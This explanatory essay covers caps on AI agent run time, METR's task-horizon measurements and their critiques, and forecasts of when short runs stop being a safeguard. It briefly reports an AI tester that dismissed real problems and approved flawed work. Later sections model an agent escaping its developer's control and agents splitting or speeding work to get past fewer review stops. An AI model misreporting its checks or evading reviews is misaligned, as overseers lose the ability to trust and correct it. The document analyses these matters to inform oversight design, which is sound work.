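Any cap that covers only some providers risks driving users to the others. Fewer will leave if the cap pauses agents at convenient points or applies only to jobs with dangerous access. A provider could measure the effect by introducing the cap for a random half of its business customers and then asking both halves where they run their long jobs. It would need to ask because its own records would show that customers had left, but not where they went.

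### Faster agents, more copies and larger steps

A time limit makes each minute more valuable, so customers have more reason to pay for a faster model or run more agents at once. The technology to get around a clock in this way already exists. Cognition advertised its SWE-1.5 coding model at up to 950 tokens a second, 13 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In ten minutes, that speed would produce up to

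950 × 600 = 570,000 tokens,

compared with about 44,000 from the slower model. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 28 hours to read it all. The agent would have obeyed a ten-minute cap and still left its reviewer with most of a working week's reading.

A limit on the number of actions encourages agents to write large scripts instead of making small edits that a person could check one by one. However, a well-written script can be easier to review than 1,000 separate edits.

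None of this shows that caps have caused such changes. Customers already wanted faster agents, and Cognition had good reason to build one even without a cap. The problem also depends partly on what the cap counts. If it counted unreviewed changes to the billing records, using a faster model or extra copies wouldn't allow any more of them. But no single count covers everything, so some displacement is likely under any cap. A company could look for it by comparing how many agents its teams used per job, how large each change was and how long reviewers spent on it, before and after it introduced a limit.

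### Dropping better safeguards

An inspector can confirm a one-hour cap in a few seconds by reading the settings, but might need weeks to judge whether a monitoring system works. A customer or regulator may therefore overestimate how much safety the cap provides.

Suppose a company would have 100 serious incidents a year without safeguards. A monitor prevents 80% of them, and a cap prevents half of those that would otherwise occur. The monitor alone leaves 20 incidents, and using both leaves ten. If the company adds the cap and then drops the monitor to save money, it has 50 incidents, two and a half times as many as it had with the monitor alone.

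The evidence that reassuring signs can mislead is stronger than the evidence that companies respond to them by dropping safeguards. In *SpecGuardBench*, none of four coding agents wrote reliable checks on more than 63% of tasks, so a report that a capped run "passed all its checks" may be weak evidence that the work is correct. Anthropic found that Claude, acting as a tester, sometimes identified real problems, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Sydney's Tangara trains had a dead-man pedal but no vigilance device, although this doesn't prove that the pedal was why they lacked one.

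A cap can create false assurance if people treat it as a substitute for other safeguards. A regulator could guard against this by giving a company no credit for a cap unless the company also showed that its monitoring, backups and access controls worked. Researchers could test for the problem cheaply by showing buyers or inspectors the same agent with and without a one-hour cap and asking which other safeguards they would require. If people required fewer when they saw the cap, that would directly support the concern.

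## How fast agents' task horizons are growing

An AI model with a task horizon of one hour can complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In 2019 the best language model, GPT-2, had a horizon of two seconds. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Researchers broadly agree that the horizon is growing very fast, but they disagree about how long it is now and whether it is a good guide to how models perform at ordinary work.

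### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe METR's original method:

1. They collected 170 tasks that a program can score. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A medium one, converting data to a new format after working out the rules from examples, takes a person 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.
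2. They timed skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in all. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.
3. They ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.
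5. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and again at 80%.

The curve in step four is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a five-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks.

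A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent may consistently succeed at some and consistently fail at others. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nor is the horizon a run time: at 8.5 times human speed, an agent would finish a 16-hour task in less than two hours.

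METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, although a company that gives an agent access to its billing records might care more about those. Extrapolating from the same curve would make the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than five minutes. To measure this directly, METR would need many more very short tasks and almost no faulty ones, because if even 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

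### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. In their first results, from March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (best estimate 207 days, 95% interval 166 to 240). If that rate continued, they expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

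In January 2026, METR released a larger set of 228 tasks. The set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the others. Measured with the new tasks, the horizon of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on the new list, had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to just over twelve.

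Models could soon do most of these tasks too. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative but warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model failed so few of the long tasks that a handful of results could change the estimate considerably.

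METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the set were that long, and METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with a new task suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, along with a new doubling time of 3.6 months. The suite includes more open-ended tasks than the original and far longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

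| Published | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 7 months, for models since 2019 | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 4.3 months, for models since 2023 | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The acceleration is less clear than the table suggests, because both the period and the tasks changed. In January, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 using largely the same models on its old and new tasks, and got 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. Most of that 21% drop came from the change of tasks. The further drop from 4.3 months to 3.6 is 16%, so a change of tasks could account for all of it. Still, the doubling time since 2023 has been clearly shorter than the original seven months on both sets of tasks.

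Other evidence also points to rapid progress this autumn. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable result. It based this mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly, along with information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a separate METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI help with the research probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

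Epoch AI's benchmark MirrorCode tests agents on much longer tasks. An agent must rebuild an existing program that it can run but whose source code it can't see, and the largest programs could take a person weeks to rebuild. The agent can compare its version's output with the original's at any time. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence about whether agents can stay on course through a very large project. It is weaker evidence about equally large projects where the customer isn't sure what the program should do, because the agent would have nothing to compare its work with.

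### Why the growth rate is firmer than the level

If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, three models with measured horizons of two, four and eight hours would have true horizons of one, two and four hours. Each horizon would still be double the one before, so the doubling time would be right.

Kwa and colleagues argued essentially that their trend is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and a set that happens to be easy for models raises all the horizons together.

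In an independent test of the trend, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were all off by about as much as one person's speed differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in one direction or the other. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

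METR's human times also leave out failed attempts, and on the longer tasks in the original set, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Suppose four people try a task, one finishes in two hours, and the others give up after six. METR would record two hours, but a typical professional needs longer. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%, so by this measure METR has been understating what models can do.

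An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. Suppose the best horizon really grew from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If METR estimated the short tasks correctly but overestimated the long ones by a factor of two, the horizon would seem to reach 16 hours, which is four doublings, or one every three months.

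METR's figures for how long tasks take humans may be inaccurate. As of January, it had estimated rather than measured the human time for 26 of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler also points out that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks. Their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional, and growth would then have been faster than METR reported. Nobody outside METR can test for this bias without more data.

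In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical modelling. The correction lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those for earlier models. METR warns that its results are becoming more sensitive to such modelling choices as AI models complete more of the tasks.

In a second re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, then rose almost steadily beyond that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than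 going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This could explain some of the fast growth since 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes that spring, so the models that followed it had an easy stretch to cross. But if the easy stretch were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once models got past 30 minutes. It didn't. In METR's January figures, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, from that November, had one of 320. That is

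log<sub>2</sub>(320 ÷ 60) ≈ 2.4 doublings in nine months,

or one about every 3.7 months. It is a comparison of only two models from one company, both with wide intervals, so it can't settle the rate. It does make a sharp slowdown after 30 minutes unlikely.

The choice of curve matters most for tasks well beyond a model's horizon. Zhao cites an analysis that fitted a different family of curves, called Weibull curves, with a shape parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Take 0.75, near the middle. A model would then complete about

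0.5<sup>10<sup>0.75</sup></sup> ≈ 2%

of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon. METR's curve, with 80% horizons five times shorter than 50% horizons, gives 12%. The two curves agree exactly at 50% and differ sixfold on the long tasks, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to know about.

None of these checks accounts for models having seen the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two thirds of the tasks from HCAST, the main source of METR's longer tasks, carry some risk of contamination, and that solutions to around a third can be found in models' training data. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions than older ones, the measured doubling time would be too short. METR's new tasks should help, at least until their solutions leak too. *Against the METR graph* describes how METR collected its human completion times as an even bigger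 problem.

### Weaker results where success is hard to judge

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on coding and mathematics because a program can check millions of answers. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because finding out whether the choice was good may take a year. A program could check most of METR's original tasks, so it was unclear how far the trend METR found applied to other kinds of work.

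METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

A year ago METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. That seems right, because one can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and graders may disagree.

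In interviews with the company, OpenAI researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", The Rundown AI reports. They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. So agents contribute some ideas, even if researchers don't trust them to choose among them.

Epoch AI found something similar when it tested six models on tasks drawn from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

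### What agents finish at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its own researchers had handed to agents. The Rundown AI gives the main figures for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unlike METR's tasks, these are real jobs, but researchers chose which ones to delegate, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period. If researchers learned to pick jobs that suit agents, the rates would rise even without better models. If they began delegating harder jobs, the rates would understate the improvement.

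The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving checking on a training run but failed at 75% of those involving complex code for running trained models.

METR's curve can turn these success rates into rough horizons if we treat tasks in the shorter group as three hours long and those in the longer group as six (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 2.8 and 5.7). A curve through the two March points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The October points give about 2.2 hours and 16 minutes. So the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew.

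The curve rests on only two points, and the 16-minute figure is far outside the range of the data. But the result helps explain why people can form opposite impressions of OpenAI's figures. Agents have become much better at getting a long job right some of the time, but there is little sign here that they have become reliable.

### Naam's critique

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have badly overestimated the length of real tasks that agents can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon for real work at Google.

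Naam also estimates that on 1 September the best models had an 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. Dividing one by the other gives

26.7 ÷ 133 ≈ 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes,

for real work at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes from the rough curve above. Naam finds that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening.

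The first of three objections in an addendum to the essay is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, might be the wrong measure. Naam converted models' scores on this index into benchmark horizons, so the horizons aren't METR's own measurements and may be too long. If the horizon started at Mythos Preview's 16 hours in spring and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached roughly 35 to 42 hours at 50% success by September. That suggests seven or eight hours at 80% success, less than a third of Naam's 26.7, although 16 hours was only a minimum. The index can also miss differences that matter at work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on it, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower on Epoch's own tasks.

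Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, which Naam criticises as irresponsible. Better results from Anthropic would weaken the figure of 133, which relies on a comparison with the best models from any company. They would matter much less for the figure of 33, which compares OpenAI's real work with benchmark estimates for matching models.

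The objection about impossible tasks seems the most important. METR removes tasks that turn out to be broken, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that nobody can reproduce. Suppose that 15% of delegated tasks can't be done by anyone. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to complete

0.80 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 94%

of the possible ones. On METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 94% horizon is only a twenty-fifth of it. The impossible tasks would therefore make the measured 80% horizon five times shorter, without the agent being any worse at the rest. They would also hold it down as models improved, which might be why the 80% horizon at OpenAI has barely moved.

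Another part of the gap may come from who is being timed. METR times professionals who are new to the project, as a contractor would be. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI's "two to four hours" refers to a researcher who knows the code, the same job might take a contractor more than ten hours, and METR would use the contractor's time.

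Multiplying the two effects gives

5 × 5 = 25 at the low end and 5 × 18 = 90 at the high end,

a range that includes both 33 and 41. The 15% is invented and the contractor figures come from few jobs, so this doesn't prove that the gap has an innocent explanation. It does show that the benchmark and the office data can differ by a factor of 33 without either being wrong.

METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and it has never claimed that its own horizon applies to all work. It also says that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Naam's criticism therefore applies mainly to forecasters who read METR's chart as a measure of what agents can do in an ordinary job, and Naam is right that it isn't one. For a manager who wants to know whether an agent will finish a day's work unaided,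 OpenAI's figures are a better starting point than METR's.

METR's figure may be the better guide to what an agent could do wrong. Breaking into a computer resembles a METR task because each attempt visibly works or fails and the agent can try again, which is one reason METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks. A plan that depended on predicting how a company's staff would react over several months would be closer to the judgement tasks, where models are still weak.

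## When the safety of short runs expires

Agents still fail at most tasks that would take a person many months, and that inability is a safeguard whatever the agents are permitted to do. The safeguard expires when the best models' task horizon reaches the length of the shortest task that could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows that length, and it probably differs between kinds of catastrophe. After that point, preventing a catastrophe would depend on permissions, monitoring, caps and the agents' own good behaviour.

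### Working out the date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

time left = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(threshold ÷ present horizon).

The logarithm counts how many doublings remain. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so 40 hours is a reasonable present horizon. It is only a round figure, since METR mostly estimated the human times for its new tasks. With a threshold of 160 hours, or one working month, and METR's latest doubling time, the time left is

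3.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(160 ÷ 40) = 3.6 × 2 = 7.2 months.

The thresholds in this table are examples, not estimates:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months left, doubling every 3.6 months | Months left, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 2.0 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20.3 | 39.5 |
| 20,000 hours | 9.0 | 32.3 | 62.8 |

A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by only 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. The doubling time can matter more, since the two rates give dates 19 months apart for a 2,000-hour threshold. At the faster rate, a company that needs a year to build a replacement safeguard has to start by the time the horizon reaches a tenth of the threshold, without knowing what the threshold is.

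A little evidence suggests that the threshold lies beyond this summer's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But the review covered only the risks from automating AI research, and METR thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The date also depends on models the public can't use. If a laboratory's private models are three months ahead of the ones METR measures, the time left is three months shorter.

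### Long plans made of short tasks

A plan that would take one person 2,000 hours may not need an agent with a 2,000-hour horizon. Cotra observes that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project splits fairly well into parts, and one that takes several working years should almost always be split. Cotra suggests that once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might delegate the parts and keep records good enough for the group to make progress on a project of any size.

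Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into separate tasks will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months.

The threshold should therefore be the length of the plan's longest indivisible part. If the longest such part of a 2,000-hour plan is a 320-hour planning task, agents need three doublings, which takes 11 months at the faster rate instead of 20. If no part takes more than 80 hours, they need one doubling. This applies only if agents do each part reliably, because a plan with 25 essential parts will usually fail if each part has an even chance of failing.

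### How reliable an agent would have to be

Toby Ord's constant-failure-rate model, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a horizon for any success rate. The horizon for a success rate p is

ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

times the 50% horizon. That is about a third for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. A 40-hour horizon therefore becomes about 13 hours at 80%, six hours at 90% and 35 minutes at 99%.

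Under this model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does. That lag is 22 months at the faster rate, and Ord put it at about four years using METR's original doubling time of seven months. If a catastrophe required a 160-hour task done with 99% reliability, agents would be 29 months from that capability, compared with seven months for 50% reliability.

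An agent trying to escape its developer's control may need that kind of reliability, because staff who notice a failed attempt can shut it down and check every other copy for the same behaviour. A criminal attacking a hospital's old computers with an open-weight model is in a much easier position, because each attempt is cheap, the result is obvious, and a failure may cost only the price of another run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face failed at most of what they tried.

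Many cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of being one that defenders notice and use to end the whole effort. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can keep trying, the chance of eventual success is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d).

In Ord's model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes a 160-hour task with probability 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, its chance of eventual success is 12% when defenders catch half of the failures and 87% when they catch one in 100. Good monitoring can keep people safe for some time after agents can occasionally succeed. Without it, short runs may stop being safe before the horizon reaches the threshold.

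But real attempts aren't independent. Zhao cites a finding that when a model tried the same METR task several times, the results were all the same in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Repeating a failed attack would therefore help less than the formula suggests, but an attack that had worked once would be more likely to work again on a similar target.

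### Whether newer data fit Ord's model

Ord's model fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. But it predicts 50% horizons about three times as long as 80% horizons, while Kwa and colleagues had measured them as four to six times as long. Ord concluded from later analyses that failure rates decline during a task, though, as Zhao argues, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same data.

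The choice of curve has a large effect on what a 40-hour horizon implies. The Weibull row here uses a shape of 0.75, and METR's row uses an 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon:

| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on 160-hour tasks | Success on 2,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate | 35 minutes | 6% | Less than one in a trillion |
| Weibull | 8 minutes | 14% | About two in a million |
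| METR's | 12 minutes | 23% | 3% |

The other two curves predict less success than Ord's on short tasks but more on very long ones, which raises the risk where an attacker can try many times. On Ord's curve, no realistic number of attempts would complete a 2,000-hour task, but on METR's a few dozen might be enough, provided that the 3% reflects luck and not a few tasks that the agent always completes. Nobody has tested these curves on tasks 50 times as long as a model's horizon, so the last column is mostly guesswork.

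People do much better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant rate would leave them succeeding at

0.5<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.4%

of 12-hour tasks, but they still completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, although averaging together people of different ability would also raise the figure. If agents are learning to recover from mistakes as people do, their success on very long tasks could rise faster than their 50% horizon suggests.

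### If agents are worse at real work

Naam found that at 80% success, the horizon for real work at OpenAI was 33 times shorter than benchmarks implied. If the same gap applied at 50% and stayed constant, it would postpone the date by

log<sub>2</sub>(33) × 3.6 ≈ 18 months.

But Faisal reports that, by Naam's account, the gap has roughly tripled since June. A rough fit to OpenAI's success rates gave a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon would take 31 months to reach 160 hours.

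The right horizon depends on the danger. The later date may be right for a plan that relies on judging how people will react, but not for a break-in, which is closer to METR's tasks.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The date could also come much sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is helping Anthropic build better AI faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure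 nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

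If the doubling time for horizons also halved, from 3.6 months to 1.8, agents would reach 160 hours in less than four months and 2,000 hours in about ten. Halving it probably counts some of the acceleration twice, because the 3.6-month figure is already partly based on recent models. The index and the horizon also measure different things. Ten months is therefore better treated as an early limit than as a forecast.

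The doubling time might keep shrinking. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, a 2,000-hour threshold would be about 16 months away instead of 20. This pattern must break down at some point, because continuing it forever would produce infinitely many doublings within 36 months.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up researchers' work by far more than twofold. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so doubling it through better methods alone requires finding those methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for their experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Finding good ideas faster also uses them up sooner, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate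 to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Cotra says that a simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. The same reasoning also includes a slowing effect, since AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. The speed-up may also have been a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit this reading, with the jump coming at Claude Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule it out. It is hard to predict next year's pace from one year of faster progress, especially when most of the evidence is hidden.

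### How earlier forecasts fared

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because growth might have sped up. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

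The horizon is now about 40 hours. The January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, which is less than three months of growth. The March forecast looks too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five months at the current rate. METR has since changed its tasks, so these comparisons are rough.

Longer-range forecasts have been further off. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours, it would reach that length in mid-2027 at the faster rate, or in early 2028 even if growth returned to the original seven-month doubling time. Experts also underestimated how much research would accelerate. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

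In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It says it met the goal with a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had succeeded, so this is weaker evidence than an outside forecast would be. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

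Some forecasts have been far too high. Naam compared real work at OpenAI and Google with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and found that the horizons in the original scenario were more than 100 times too long. Yet Mowshowitz considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the same scenario. They can both be right, because Naam was looking at the jobs agents finish and Mowshowitz at how fast research is moving. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how much of it carries over to ordinary work, so anyone using the formula should calculate one date for benchmarks and another for ordinary work, and update both with every new measurement.

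### What a cap adds once agents can do long tasks

While agents can't carry out long plans, a cap mainly limits accidents. Once they can, it also forces a long plan to pass a series of reviews. At 8.5 times human speed, an agent would need almost 19 hours to do 160 hours of human work. With a one-hour cap, it would have to stop 18 times before it finished. If each review had an independent 10% chance of catching a harmful plan, the chance that the plan got through would be

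0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 15%.

The ability to do harder tasks doesn't reduce how many times a cap stops an agent, though it may help the agent make its work look harmless. Agents are stopped fewer times if they work faster or split the work among subagents. If the agents became twice as fast and four of them could share the plan, they would finish in about 2.4 hours. The same cap would stop them only twice, and their chance of getting past both stops would rise to 81%.

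To keep the original protection, the company would have to set

cap = human hours allowed between reviews ÷ (speed × number of agents).

Allowing 8.5 human hours between reviews gives a cap of one hour for the original agent. For four agents at 17 times human speed, it gives

8.5 ÷ (17 × 4) = 0.125 hours, or seven and a half minutes.

A regulator that set a one-hour limit would have to keep shortening it or cap the amount of unreviewed work instead. Either way, someone would have to review more than a working day's output every seven and a half minutes. A company that can't find enough reviewers would have to run fewer agents, slow them down or limit what they can access.
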